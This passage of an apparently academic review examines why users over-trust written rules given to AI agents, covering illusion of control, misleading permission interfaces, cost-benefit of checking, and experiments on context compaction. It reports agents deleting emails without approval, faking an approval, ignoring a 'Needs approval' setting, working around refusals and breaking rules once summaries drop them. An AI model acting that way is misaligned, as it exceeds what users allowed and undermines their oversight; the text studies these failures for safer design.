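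The user also gets different feedback. A person whose clicks work 85% of the time soon sees some of them fail, but a user whose rule has held in all 30 runs so far has little reason to give a low estimate of their control.

This reply preserves the prediction that users will trust written rules too much, but it does not support the illusion account, which also requires that writing a rule adds to the trust. If the error comes from limited information, anyone who watched the same 30 runs would make it, including a colleague who had never written a rule.

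### Authors and people handed the same rule

The account therefore predicts that people who write a rule will over-trust it more than people who receive the same rule from someone else. A researcher could test this by matching rules the way Langer matched tickets. People assigned at random to one group would write rules for an agent, and people in the other group would each receive one of those rules word for word. The researcher would then count how many of the agent's actions each person checked. Random assignment would prevent the problem that Klusowski and colleagues found, in which people make the choice that matches a belief they already hold.

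The best time to measure would be the first run. The illusion account, unlike the attention account, implies that people who wrote the rules will be less careful than the other group from the start, since they already have the intention and the involvement. If both groups start out equally careful and relax at the same rate over the following weeks, writing the rules doesn't affect how careful people are.

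It could be reasonable for people who write a rule to trust it somewhat more than others do. They know what the rule is for, and it probably suits their own task better than a stranger's. To show that they trust it too much, the researcher would also need to know how often the rule fails for each group and compare that rate with how much checking each group does.

The gap should also persist, at least partly, when both groups know how the safeguard works, including that compaction can remove a written instruction. Thompson argues that people judge control from intention and visible connection, and a fact about context windows changes neither. The evidence from gambling is mixed. Clark and Wohl cite a course on the mathematics of gambling that improved undergraduates' test results but had no effect on how much they gambled. They also cite laboratory work in which instructions to think analytically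 reduced the illusion. If a short explanation made writers as careful as everyone else, the problem would be mostly missing information, and expert users, who already have that information, should rarely have the problem.

In experiments by Dietvorst and colleagues, participants relied on a model about equally whether they could change its forecasts by 2 percentiles or by 10. If users also respond to having a safeguard and pay little attention to its strength, they should relax about as much after typing a rule in the chat as after setting a "never" rule that software enforces. Only experiments in which people set rules for an agent can test this.

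## The view that interfaces make instructions look like enforced limits

On the third account, the product is at fault. A user types "never delete anything without asking", and the agent replies that it won't and that it has saved the rule. The user has set a limit in the usual words, in a place the software provides for rules, and has received a confirmation. Unless something on the screen shows otherwise, the user can reasonably conclude that the limit is enforced. Someone can make this mistake without an inflated sense of control or a lapse of attention, and a colleague shown the same screen would make it too.

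### What the makers tell users, and where

Anthropic clearly distinguishes instructions from enforced limits near the top of its guide to instruction files. A table for administrators in the same guide assigns blocked commands, blocked file paths and sandboxing to the settings, and code style and compliance reminders to CLAUDE.md. In the troubleshooting section, Anthropic adds that the model receives CLAUDE.md as an ordinary user message, with "no guarantee of strict compliance".

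Other wording in the same guide could easily mislead. Another table gives "security policies" as an example of what an organization might put in its CLAUDE.md. Users can split their instructions into files in a folder called "rules", and the sample folder includes a file named security.md, although the model treats these files as guidance too. Anthropic writes that organization-wide instructions "always apply regardless of individual settings", which is true only in the sense that the text always loads. The most confusing example is a sample of managed-settings.json, a file in which administrators set enforced rules. The sample contains the sentence "Never push directly to main", but under a key that only passes the text to the model. An administrator could use the same file to actually block pushing.

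The acknowledgements are also ambiguous. Claude Code displays "Writing memory" when the agent saves a note, which confirms only that the text is on disk. At the start of a session, the software loads the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of the memory index, whichever is shorter. The agent opens the more detailed notes only when it decides it needs them. A user could therefore reasonably believe from the message that a rule is in effect, even though the model never reads it in a later session.

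OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* distinguishes the sandbox, which determines what its coding agent Codex can technically do, from the approval policy, which determines when Codex must ask for approval. When Codex runs locally, the operating system by default confines its edits to the current workspace and blocks its network access. Users therefore have an enforced boundary before they write any instructions, so mistaking an instruction for a limit does less harm. Codex can still damage files in the workspace, but the folder that holds their version history is read-only by default.

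OpenClaw's security guide described guardrails in the system prompt as "soft guidance" in its section on prompt injection. Users wondering whether their agent will keep a promise about their own inbox have little reason to read about attackers. OpenClaw has since split the guide into more than a dozen pages. One of them, *Prompt injection*, rates the recommended models as a real protection because they resist attacks better than older ones, but still advises hard enforcement wherever the user could not accept the possible damage.

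All three developers explain the difference between instructions and enforced limits in their documentation. But users form their beliefs about a rule while typing it into a chat or a file, and many will read the documentation only after something has gone wrong.

### Mode errors in the cockpit

Aviation researchers have studied a similar problem for decades. A mode is a state of a system that determines what its controls do, and a mode error is an action that would have been right in a different mode. Aviation Today's *Reducing Mode Errors Through Design* (2005) gives the example of someone who presses the power button on a universal remote to turn on the DVD player, but turns off the television because the remote is in TV mode.

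Sarter and Woods (1993) studied how airline pilots work with the flight management system, a computer that can fly a route the pilots program into it. Their report for NASA includes an account of pilots' experience operating the system, an experiment on how well they understood and kept track of it, and a paper titled "How in the world did I ever get into that mode?" The pilots were trained professionals, and the system was carrying out a program they had entered themselves.

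A pilot can misunderstand what the automation is doing in two ways. The pilot may enter a value that means something else in the current mode. In several incidents, crews apparently entered a descent angle while the autopilot was set to treat the number as a vertical speed, and the aircraft descended much too fast. One distracted crew took about ten seconds to notice. The system can also change modes without any action from the crew.

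Both have counterparts in agents. The words "never push to main" can block a push or merely discourage it, depending on where the user puts them. Compaction resembles an automatic mode change because it can remove a limit without the user doing anything. However, cockpits display information about the current mode, and crews still often fail to notice from it that they have misjudged the situation. An agent user may have no equivalent display.

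Some agent settings also have misleading names. Claude Code's "dontAsk" mode denies calls that would otherwise need approval, as *Stop asking me* (2026) explains, though a user might expect it to let the agent proceed without asking. That mistake at least leaves the agent more restricted than the user expects. In Codex, setting the approval policy to "never" means the agent never asks the user, which leaves the sandbox as the main restraint.

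OpenClaw's security audit command checks a user's configuration for several errors of this kind. According to OpenClaw, it flags entries in a list of denied commands that "look effective" but match only exact command names, not the text of a shell command. It also flags sandbox settings that a user has filled in while the sandbox is off. The developers presumably added these checks because users were making these mistakes.

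### Permission settings that didn't do what their labels implied

For *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) compared 21 proposed permission systems with five commercial agents in May and June 2026. The agents were the Claude chatbot, the desktop agents Claude Cowork and Codex, ChatGPT, and ChatGPT's agent mode, which controls a remote browser. They created fresh accounts, connected a test Gmail account or a local folder where the product allowed it, and gave each agent tasks under every available setting. Then they revoked the access and checked whether the agent still had it.

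The Claude chatbot let users set each kind of action to "Always allow", "Needs approval" or "Blocked". With "Needs approval" selected, it created an email draft without asking, and the request was marked in the browser's log as not requiring approval. When Michael and Roesner asked why, the chatbot replied that it had inferred permission from their prompt. They reproduced this at least three times and reported it to Anthropic in July.

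The harm was slight, since they had asked for an email and a draft can be deleted. They also had to infer that a model was making the decision, because the product is closed and a chatbot's explanation of its own behavior is weak evidence. But the setting was in a permissions menu, where a careful user would go for an enforced rule rather than a written instruction.

Claude Cowork's request for permission to delete files implied that the permission would end when the user started a new task, but it still applied if the user reopened the old session. Michael and Roesner found no way to revoke it within the app. ChatGPT's agent mode had no permission settings and opened Gmail without asking for approval, which ordinary ChatGPT needed. Codex did better. Its switch for letting a model review approval requests was visible and off by default.

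The academic proposals show that a rule written in ordinary language need not be weak. Six of the 21 let users write policies this way, and in two of these, FORGE and IronCurtain, a model translates the user's words into a policy that conventional software can enforce. A user of either system who assumed a typed rule was binding would be largely right. The same sentence therefore provides very different protection in different products, and users cannot tell from its wording which kind they have.

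### Agent security as an interaction problem

Drawing on 59 papers, 21 production systems and 26 security plugins, Wang, Li and Tian (2026) argue in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* that an agent is secure only if its actions match what the user intends, and that the intention has to come from the user. They conclude that software needs good ways for people to express limits and to understand what happens to those limits. Of the 21 systems, 16 let users set boundaries, 15 ask for approval as the agent works, and 14 let users write policies.

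They call a policy in a file such as CLAUDE.md "no better than asking the agent to promise to behave", because the model that might misbehave also has to interpret the policy. That overstates how often such policies fail, since models follow many of them, but it accurately describes the kind of protection they offer. Their own count puts ordinary-language instructions and formal rules in the same policy category, so the figure of 14 doesn't show how many products enforce what their users write. Translating instructions into rules isn't a complete solution either. Wang and colleagues cite AgentSpec, a system whose automatically generated rules covered only about 71% of the necessary constraints.

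They also criticize invisible safeguards, because users who cannot see a check cannot judge how far to trust it or work out why it blocked something. In April 2026 they found no production system that judged actions by inferring the user's intent, and took this as a sign that the industry had learned to rely on people. That finding seems inconsistent with current products. Claude Code's auto mode and Codex's optional auto-review both use a model to judge whether the user has authorized an action, so the concern about invisible checks now applies to widely used agents.

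The obvious objection is that better models will make all this unnecessary. Wang and colleagues reply that some requests are ambiguous because the model lacks information about the user, which greater capability cannot supply. That reply applies to a request like "clean up the project", but "ask before deleting" is hardly ambiguous. If models almost never broke such an instruction, and the software never lost it, mistaking it for an enforced limit would do little harm. How much the interface matters therefore depends partly on how often written instructions fail.

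### How practitioners read permissions and refusals

Between June and August 2026, Salerno, Gao and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners who use agents (*Let the Agent Do It?*, 2026). They then surveyed 115 others, about 61% of whom had used AI assistants for more than a year. In the survey, 73% believed they fully understood their agents' behavior, but 63% had doubts about whether agents were taking the actions they claimed. Almost half of the interviewees said they understood agents only partly or not at all.

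Two interviewees described agents that did more than they were asked without exceeding their permissions. One had given an agent access to a whole workspace and asked it to change a single project, but it changed others as well. The other gave an agent full permission and found that it had created extra files and edited the README. The software enforced the permissions correctly in both cases. The users had expected the task description to limit the agent too, but it was only a written instruction.

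A third interviewee was debugging with Codex in a mode that was supposed to ask for permission, and refused several requests. After a while the agent stopped asking and continued in another way. The interviewee felt that it had worked around the refusals, but could not tell whether the new approach respected them. A user who clicks "deny" may mean to forbid the agent from opening a password file or to forbid any approach that requires the password, a distinction that Salerno and colleagues point out.

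According to Anthropic, answering "No" without a comment in Claude Code's main conversation stops the agent's turn, but if the user adds a comment, the agent receives it as the reason for the refusal and keeps working. Someone who answers "No, stay away from the production database" therefore blocks only one command. Although this answer is more careful than a plain "No", it leaves the agent running with only a written instruction to keep it away from the database.

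What a user is approving can be just as unclear. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, a 2026 analysis of 290 reports of file damage by agents, found that uninformative approval prompts contributed to the damage in 31 of them. It gives the example of a prompt to run "python3 setup.py". The command looks routine, but approving it authorizes whatever code the script contains.

These studies show that users misjudge what a permission or a refusal covers, but they don't directly show that users mistake written rules for enforced ones. Salerno and colleagues relied on volunteers' own accounts and did not test whether the volunteers could tell which of their limits the software enforced. About half the respondents said they constrained agents in advance, for example through configuration or skills (reusable instructions for an agent). That answer combines limits the software enforces with guidance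 it does not.

### The reply that experts know the difference

Expert users presumably know that a sentence in a chat is not access control. A course at UT Austin teaches this distinction, and its slides describe the boundary around an agent as "Enforced by the OS, not by good intentions". Yue seems to have known it too. Before the deletion, she had removed the instructions she could find that told her agent to be proactive, which suggests that she saw instructions as competing influences on the model. The interface probably did not lead the director of alignment at a major AI lab to mistake her instruction for an enforced limit.

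A defender of the interface account can answer that users may know what kind of safeguard they have without knowing whether it is still working. Yue could have understood that her instruction was only text and still not have known that it was gone. Users also can't work out from general knowledge what each enforced control covers, and the University of Vermont publishes a table to explain this for Claude Code. For example, the sandbox's file-reading limits apply to shell commands but not to the agent's built-in file-reading tool, which needs a separate permission rule. Michael and Roesner, who are security researchers, confirmed the unannounced approval in a browser log that few users would open.

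This answer revises the account to fit experts, so that their mistake comes mostly from hidden changes and misleading labels and much less from confusing text with enforcement. It also leaves some reliance on instructions unexplained. An expert may knowingly choose a written instruction over an enforced rule because typing a sentence takes a few seconds and configuring a restricted login may take half an hour. A clearer interface wouldn't change that decision unless it also made the stronger safeguard easier to set up.

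### What a clearer display should change

If the interface causes the misplaced trust, showing users which rules are enforced should correct it. An agent could label each rule as either "the agent will try to follow this" or "the software blocks this", and alert the user when compaction removes an instruction. On this view, users would then check more often when a rule is only written and less often when it is enforced. If they became more cautious about every rule, the labels would be working only as a general warning.

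Current products provide parts of such a display. In Claude Code, one command lists the permission rules and the settings file each came from, and another lists the instruction files that are loaded. But users have to remember to open these separate lists, and neither shows whether an instruction typed in the chat remains after compaction. One of Salerno and colleagues' interviewees wanted a persistent place to see which permissions were active.

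The other accounts predict different results. If attention is the problem, the labels might help at first, but users would stop looking at them after weeks without a failure. If writing a rule creates the false confidence, the person who wrote it should remain more confident than others who see the same label.

In the cockpit studies, pilots had displays and still misjudged what the automation was doing, so a label in such an experiment might fail because users don't notice it. Researchers would need to ask users which of their rules the software enforces before measuring how closely they watch the agent. If users who answer correctly still watch the agent no more closely on written rules than on enforced ones, the interface isn't the cause of their misplaced trust.

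## The view that experienced users delegate sensibly

According to the fourth account, most experienced users watch their agents closely enough. Checking takes time, and most of an agent's actions are harmless or easy to undo. Someone who has run an agent hundreds of times and now checks it less may have learned how much checking it needs. The other three accounts offer possible explanations for watching an agent too little: a lapse of attention, an illusion of control and a misleading screen.

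### How much checking is enough

In 2000, Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki objected that researchers can't establish automation complacency without first working out how much monitoring the failure rate and the stakes warrant. To call behavior complacent, they wrote, "is to blame the operator for failure to detect signals", when the real fault may be poor system design. The aviation consultancy Aerossurance quotes the passage in its article *Complacency*.

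A missed failure is weak evidence by itself that someone checks too rarely, because even people who check at the right rate will miss some. Someone with four equally important displays can watch each only a quarter of the time, and a brief fault may come and go while they watch another. People check too rarely only if they check less often than the likelihood and severity of failure justify.

Some of the classic experiments are open to this objection. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh measured how many malfunctions their participants noticed, which does not show whether they looked too rarely. Manzey and colleagues could judge this because they knew which readings a student needed before confirming a diagnosis, and their students checked nearly all of them.

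Bagheri and Jamieson (2004), in *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency*, tried to calculate the right rate of monitoring for a flight simulation with several tasks, one of them automated. They assigned a penalty to each way of dividing attention and looked for the one with the lowest penalty. When they applied the model to earlier data, they found that participants with constant, highly reliable automation had monitored inefficiently but became more efficient over time, whereas complacency should have made them less efficient. The model also fits poorly with the delegation view, because the best way to monitor was the same however reliable the automation was, so a good record alone would not have justified monitoring less in that task.

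People can also rely on automation too little. Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in Automation*, distinguish misuse, in which people rely on automation inappropriately, from disuse, in which they reject capabilities it has. An expert who approves 200 harmless file edits one at a time may be an example of disuse. Lee and See also argue that trust guides reliance when a system is too complex to understand completely. Nearly all agent users face such a system, so relying on trust is not in itself an error.

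People may also be called "complacent" whether they failed to see a risk or saw it and accepted it. In a 2012 conference paper described by Aerossurance, Gemma Innes-Jones recommended asking which had happened. Only the first involves misplaced trust. A 2015 railway near miss at Bessacarr, near Doncaster, seems to be an example of such trust. A team of track workers walked back to their site after lunch without having the trains stopped. They relied on having walked the other way safely that morning, which is very little evidence when someone could be killed.

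### What Anthropic's usage data show

The best evidence that experienced users delegate sensibly comes from Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which covers use of its coding agent, Claude Code, in late 2025 and early 2026. Users with fewer than 50 sessions ran about 20% of their sessions on full auto-approve, and by 750 sessions the share was over 40%. More experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for users with around 10 sessions. A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops.

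Anthropic interprets the two trends together as a change in how users oversee the agent. New users approve each action in advance and so rarely need to interrupt. Experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong, which the company says "indicates some form of active monitoring". Anthropic considers oversight effective when users can intervene when it matters.

Experience here means long use of the agent, and the most experienced users used it unusually heavily. The figures include only people who signed up after September 19, 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by publication in February had averaged about five a day. People who work this way may have been more willing to use auto-approve from the start, in which case the increase partly reflects who kept using the product.

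Experienced users' higher interruption rate may not reflect closer attention. A user who gets an approval prompt can redirect the agent there, but a user on auto-approve has to interrupt it, so the rate could double while the total amount of checking fell. Anthropic acknowledges that experienced users may also attempt harder tasks, which need more human input, and that its default settings steered new users towards approving each action.

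Most of the common reasons for interrupting had little to do with safety. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, which Anthropic's own model sorted by reason, 32% were users supplying missing technical context or corrections. Another 17% came when the agent was slow, hanging or doing too much, and 7% when the user had received enough help to continue alone. Some of the corrections may have prevented harm, but the data don't show how many.

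Anthropic also examined nearly a million actions by agents that its customers had built on its models. Only 0.8% appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. If that is right, a user can reasonably leave most of the others unchecked. But humans were involved in some way in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks and only 67% on complex ones such as writing a compiler. Complex tasks are not necessarily riskier, and approving every step of a long task is impractical, but careful delegation would not obviously produce this pattern.

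Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), published in August, reports newer figures that don't continue the same series. In 25% of interactive sessions, users started in a mode that skips approval prompts, and 62% of users had either used that mode or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. Anthropic did not break these figures down by experience. It has since made review by a second model the default on most plans, so running without approval prompts no longer necessarily means running unchecked.

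The August figures also show that users approved 97% of permission prompts but rejected 39% of the plans the agent proposed. Anthropic takes the 97% as a sign that many users click through reflexively, but it could also be about right if nearly all the commands were safe. The rejected plans at least show that users don't approve everything, and users' knowledge of what they want is most useful when they review a plan.

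### Oversight before and after the agent runs

*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) gives a different picture of how experienced users supervise agents. It draws on interviews with 17 developers in July and August 2025. All of them used agents for professional work at least weekly, and most had programmed for seven years or more. They oversaw their agents in four ways.

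A priori control means limiting the agent through settings or instructions before giving it a task. One developer kept a list of things the agent must never delete, while another used the defaults. In co-planning, the developer and the agent draft a plan together and divide the work into small pieces. Real-time monitoring means watching the agent work and intervening. Post hoc review means reading the changed code or running tests afterwards.

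The developers talked most about reviewing agents' work afterwards and rarely monitored agents in real time. Most never made a point of looking at the agent's reasoning while it worked. This does not fit Anthropic's suggestion of active monitoring, but it is consistent with the broader claim that experienced users delegate sensibly. Dhanorkar and colleagues think the developers had little need to watch, because the tasks were small and finished quickly, and the developers could check the code before using it.

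They also reviewed the agent's work more closely when the stakes were higher. One said of serious software engineering, "I read every single line." Another was happy to let an agent "run wild" on a prototype for a demonstration.

To save time, the developers used rules of thumb. They assumed that the agent had followed its plan, accepted passing tests as proof that the code was correct, and skimmed summaries for signs of trouble. Dhanorkar and colleagues call such habits "not lazy shortcuts but necessary adaptations". That is plausible for these three, at least if the tests are good. A fourth rule, trusting the agent in unfamiliar areas, is harder to defend. One developer said they usually had to trust the model when working with a code library they didn't know. Developers who follow this rule check the agent's work least in the areas where they are most likely to miss a mistake.

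The sample was small, and 12 of the 17 participants worked at the same company as the researchers. The participants' habits also suit code better than email, since a developer can reject a bad change before it takes effect, but reviewing an inbox afterwards does not restore a permanently deleted message.

Other experienced users seem to want selective oversight too. In a survey reported in *Hedwig* (2026), 11 of 21 users of coding agents preferred the agent to check in at key milestones, and another 2 wanted it to check in only when something risky or unexpected happened. Nearly all of them had programmed for at least eight years. These stated preferences may differ from how they work.

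### Trust in OpenClaw, task by task

People who delegate sensibly should trust the same agent with some actions and not others. Pochampally, An and Chen (2026), in *Assistant or Actor?*, tested this with 20 computer science undergraduates and OpenClaw, the agent Yue used. Each student used it to find a payment deadline in a folder, write and send an email to a professor, compare internship offers, plan a schedule and check which file to submit for an assignment. After each task, they rated the agent from 1 to 5 on several questions.

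Trust averaged 3.10 for the email and between 3.80 and 3.95 for the other four tasks. The wish to be asked before the agent acted averaged 4.65 for the email and no more than 2.85 for the others. High stakes alone did not produce this reaction, since the assignment check, which the researchers had designed as the highest-stakes task, scored only 2.40 on the wish to be asked. In that task the agent only recommended a file, which the student could look at before submitting, whereas an email reaches another person and can't be recalled.

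The students were new to this kind of agent, so the experiment provides no direct evidence about experts. They also all did the tasks in the same order, and the version of OpenClaw they used sent the email without showing it to them first. All 20 mentioned the lack of a preview as a concern. Pochampally and colleagues acknowledge that the low trust was partly a reaction to that design.

Another difficulty for the delegation view is that the students gave these ratings after the agent had sent the email. One said they had told it to send the message but still expected it to stop for a review. The ratings show that people can tell which actions deserve a check, but not that they arrange one in advance.

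### What a check costs and what it saves

The argument for checking some actions and not others becomes clearer with numbers. A check is worth making if it saves more than it costs, and its average saving is

*chance of harm × chance that the check catches it × size of the loss.*

For a developer whose time is worth $120 an hour, a five-second check costs about $0.17. If an action has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing harm and the check has a 50% chance of catching it, then for a possible loss of $500 the check saves 0.0001 × 0.5 × $500, or $0.025, on average. That is about 15% of its cost. For a possible loss of $50,000, the check saves $2.50, or 15 times its cost. At these odds, checking is worth the money once the possible loss exceeds about $3,300.

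The agent might take 1,000 actions, where a mistake would cost $500 in 990 of them and $50,000 in the other 10.

| What the developer checks | Cost of checking | Average loss prevented | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 actions | $166.67 | $49.75 | –$116.92 |
| Only the 10 costly actions | $1.67 | $25.00 | +$23.33 |
| Nothing | $0 | $0 | $0 |

Checking everything is worse than checking nothing, and the best of the three policies leaves 99% of the actions unchecked. That policy is good because of which actions are checked, though an observer who saw only the overall checking rate might call the developer complacent. Ten checks chosen at random would cost the same $1.67 and prevent an average loss of only about $0.50. The developer has to know which kinds of action could be expensive and make sure that the agent stops for those. A standing rule set to "ask" can do this for deletions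 or outgoing email while file edits run without approval.

A 50% chance of catching a dangerous action may be too high an estimate. Anthropic hired 1,053 paid testers for a coding study and replaced one permission prompt in each session with one for a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. At that rate, a check against a $50,000 loss still saves $0.68 on average, but a check against a $10,000 loss saves less than $0.14 and is no longer worth its cost. However, the testers had less reason to be careful than users working on their own projects.

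They also did worse as sessions went on, refusing about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, so the value of checking a $50,000 action fell from $0.85 to $0.25. If the earlier prompts caused the decline, asking about harmless actions makes the important checks less effective as well as wasting time. Willison similarly concludes that making people click "OK" every few steps is "clearly not going to result in safe behavior".

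The same arithmetic can count against experienced users. At $120 an hour, spending half an hour to set up a restricted login instead of relying on a written instruction costs $60. If an action has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a $50,000 loss, its expected cost is $5. A login that removed the risk completely would pay for itself after 12 such actions. For anyone who regularly runs the agent on something valuable, relying on the instruction alone probably costs more than it saves.

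Users who delegate sensibly would therefore check deletions much more often than edits, and become more careful when they move an agent from a test account to a real one. They would also watch an action more closely when a written instruction covers it than when an enforced rule does. If their checking instead declined equally for every kind of action, they would be responding to the agent's general record, as the attention account predicts.

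### Harms that users miss

Interruption rates reflect only the problems that users noticed. A user who interrupts in 9% of turns may be catching almost every problem or missing most of them, and Anthropic's February data cannot show which because they do not include a count of missed harms.

For its August article, Anthropic used a model to grade sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had already flagged. Among the flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for, on the scale of deleting rows from a production database. The figure can't be applied to ordinary use because it covers only flagged sessions, but it does show that some serious harms get past users who approve actions by hand.

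The calculation also needs a failure rate, and users rarely know one. A common rule in statistics is that after *n* trials without a failure, one can be 95% confident only that the failure rate is below about 3/*n*. To support the assumed rate of 1 in 10,000, a user would need about 30,000 actions without harm. A heavy user could reach that in 750 sessions of 40 actions each. But if only 0.8% of those actions were irreversible, as on Anthropic's platform, about 240 would be. If none of those caused harm, the user could rule out only failure rates above about 1 in 80 for irreversible actions. At 1 in 80, a check with a 50% chance of preventing a $50,000 loss would be worth more than $300.

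Long experience is good evidence about routine actions but much weaker evidence about the few that could do the most damage. Users who rely on it also assume that they noticed every failure and that conditions will stay the same. Conditions changed for Yue when she moved from the toy inbox to her real one. Measurements of how often agents break written instructions can give users a better starting estimate than their own clean record.

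## Do written instructions hold over long agent runs?

The more often written instructions fail, the more of expert users' trust in them is misplaced. Compaction can remove an instruction from the context, or the model can disobey one that is still there. These failures need different fixes, because a more obedient model can't follow an instruction that has been removed, and safer storage doesn't help if the model would have disobeyed anyway. Users' reports rarely show which failure occurred, so the best evidence comes from experiments that separate the two.

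### Reproducing the inbox deletion

In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) based an experiment on the inbox deletion of February 2026. They gave an agent a mailbox of 460 emails, about 157,000 tokens in total, mostly from the archive of the energy company Enron. The agent could list, read and delete emails without an approval prompt. It was told to go through the whole inbox and suggest what to delete, but "don't act until I tell you to." Once the context passed 100,000 tokens, the software compacted it using the same summary prompt as OpenClaw. A script then sent the agent messages such as "keep going", but never approved a deletion.

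The agent deleted nothing before compaction in any of the 100 sessions, but it deleted emails in 30 of them afterwards. The script had also said "keep going" before compaction, so that phrase alone does not explain the change. The summary omitted the condition in 75 sessions, and the agent deleted emails in 28 of those (37%), compared with 2 of the 25 sessions (8%) where the summary kept it.

The researchers also ran the same 100 continuations with the condition restated straight after compaction, and the number of sessions with deletions fell to 13. In one kind of failure, the agent wrote something resembling an approval itself and then deleted an email. In another, it asked for confirmation while calling the delete function and eventually deleted eight messages.

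The percentages are less precise than 100 sessions would suggest. The researchers produced 20 runs up to the point of compaction and continued each with five different phrases, so there were only 20 summaries, and 5 of them kept the condition. The model was gpt-oss-120b, an open model released by OpenAI in August 2025 and much weaker than the models most expert users now run. The experiment makes Yue's diagnosis credible, but it can't show what happened on her machine.

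### How often a summary keeps an instruction

In a larger test, Wang and colleagues placed 15 different instructions, such as never opening files in a confidential folder, at the start of histories about 100,000 tokens long. They compacted the histories in several ways and had another model judge whether each instruction was still there. On average, 17% of the instructions remained.

Results varied widely around that average. Two of the eight methods shorten the history without summarizing it. One keeps only the latest turns, and the other deletes words that a small model marks as dispensable. Both kept almost none of the instructions. The six methods that write summaries kept about 23% on average. GPT-5.4-mini, tested on histories of 220,000 tokens, did best. With OpenClaw's summary prompt, it kept 98% of the instructions in research tasks and 88% in tool-using tasks, but only 7% in long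 chats that the researchers stitched together from many separate conversations.

Users can make their instructions somewhat more likely to survive compaction. In the tool-using tasks, gpt-oss-120b with OpenClaw's prompt kept 36% of instructions from the first message and 80% of those from the last message before compaction. Calling an instruction important and saying that it applied for the rest of the session raised its survival rate from 24% to 37%. Repeating an instruction up to about ten times also helped, but going past 30 added little. Many users, however, state their limits once, at the start, where most of the summarizing models were most likely to lose them.

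Stronger models also lose instructions. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.3-Codex on a task that took hours. The agent had to rebuild a program from scratch using only a working copy and its documentation. The prompt set three rules: do not copy the program, do not use the internet, and write an original implementation. After each compaction, another model checked which rules the new summary still stated.

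The summary prompt asked for constraints that should persist, but on average about one of the three rules was missing after the first compaction, about two after the tenth, and 2.65 after the thirtieth. Summaries by Claude Opus 4.6 omitted 0.51 rules on average and never all three, while those by GPT-5.4 omitted 1.76. Summaries by GPT-5.3-Codex omitted 2.73, and 80% of them contained none of the rules.

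These figures measure lost rules and don't show that the loss caused any cheating. The agents that cheated in these runs had started cheating before the first compaction. The researchers also forced compaction at between 160,000 and 380,000 tokens, although Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 can hold about a million. In ordinary use, those two models would compact much less often, and many sessions would end without any compaction.

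The same researchers then looked at 44 real coding sessions in which a user had steered an agent through at least one compaction. Of the 269 instructions they found still in force, 81% survived into the next summary, compared with 17% in the artificial histories. The rate was probably higher in part because real instructions often concern the work in progress, which a summary has to describe anyway.

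The losses were concentrated in the instructions that act as safeguards. Summaries lost 6% of the specifications of what to build, but 36% of the instructions about how to work and 37% of those about what to leave alone. Salle and colleagues suggest that an agent can recover a specification by rereading its own files, whereas a limit on its conduct, such as "Don't delete anything until I say so", exists only in the conversation. The rate for each category is imprecise because the 269 instructions were spread over seven categories, but the gap is large.

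A long session can compact several times. If each compaction had a 37% chance of removing a limit, only a quarter of limits would survive three. The decline is probably slower, because a limit that reaches one summary may be easier to carry into the next. In the program-rebuilding task, an average of one of the three rules remained at the tenth compaction, whereas a constant rate of loss would have removed nearly all of them.

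### Whether losing the instruction causes the overreach

Agents might overstep late in a run for reasons other than losing their written limits, such as the amount of text or the pressure to finish. Two sets of experiments tested this by varying whether the agent still had those limits.

In *The Missing Boundary*, Ying, Wu and colleagues (2026) ran five models through simulated office and computing tasks. Each task had a permitted way forward, but at some point the agent could also take a forbidden action. In one task, the agent had to prepare to return a faulty service to an earlier version but wait for the release owner's approval before making the switch. Across ten tasks, agents overstepped their limits in 62% of 250 runs when the experimenters had left those limits out of the summary, and in none of 250 runs when the limits were in view.

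On four of the tasks, the researchers added a third version, in which they compacted the history but kept the limits.

| What the agent had | Runs with overreach |
|---|---|
| Full history | 0 of 100 |
| Summary that kept the limits | 0 of 100 |
| Summary without the limits | 87 of 100 |

Compaction by itself therefore did no harm in these tasks. The experimenters removed the limits on purpose, put the agents under time pressure and chose four tasks that had already produced a lot of overreach, so the 87% does not estimate how often agents overstep in practice. The behavior is also hard to call disobedience, because an agent that has to restore a service, has the earlier version ready and has no indication that it needs approval will naturally go ahead.

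*Governance Decay* (Chen, 2026) tested whether models still follow a rule after compaction, which replaces the session's history with a summary. Each session started with a rule, such as never emailing anyone outside the company, continued with ordinary work and ended with a request that would break the rule. The models wrote the summaries themselves, so some summaries kept the rule and some didn't. Seven models never broke a rule while they had the full history. After one compaction, they did what the rule prohibited in 30% of runs, compared with 47% when they were never given the rule. Violation rates after compaction were 0% for GLM-5.1, 19% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, 41% for GPT-5.4-mini, and 59% for both DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi-K2.5.

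Chen also examined 405 compacted histories, some of which contained text planted to push the rule out. Agents never broke the rule when the summary kept it, but broke it 38% of the time when the summary lost it. That is close to the 37% in the inbox experiment, which used different models and tasks.

Whether the agent broke rules seems to have depended more on the model that wrote the summary than on the one that acted on it. GLM-5.1 broke rules in 7% of runs when it worked from its own summaries and in 53% when it worked from DeepSeek's, though there were only 15 runs of each. A user who picks an agent because its main model is careful may get less protection than expected if a cheaper model writes the summaries.

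Compaction mostly affected rules that the models would not have followed without being told. It raised violations of company-specific rules, such as a spending limit, by 50 percentage points, but raised violations of general safety norms, such as not disabling audit logs, by only 6. A request to wait before deleting old newsletters is closer to a spending limit, because the deletion doesn't look dangerous. An expert who has seen a model refuse obviously harmful requests could easily overestimate how reliably it will follow this kind of request after compaction.

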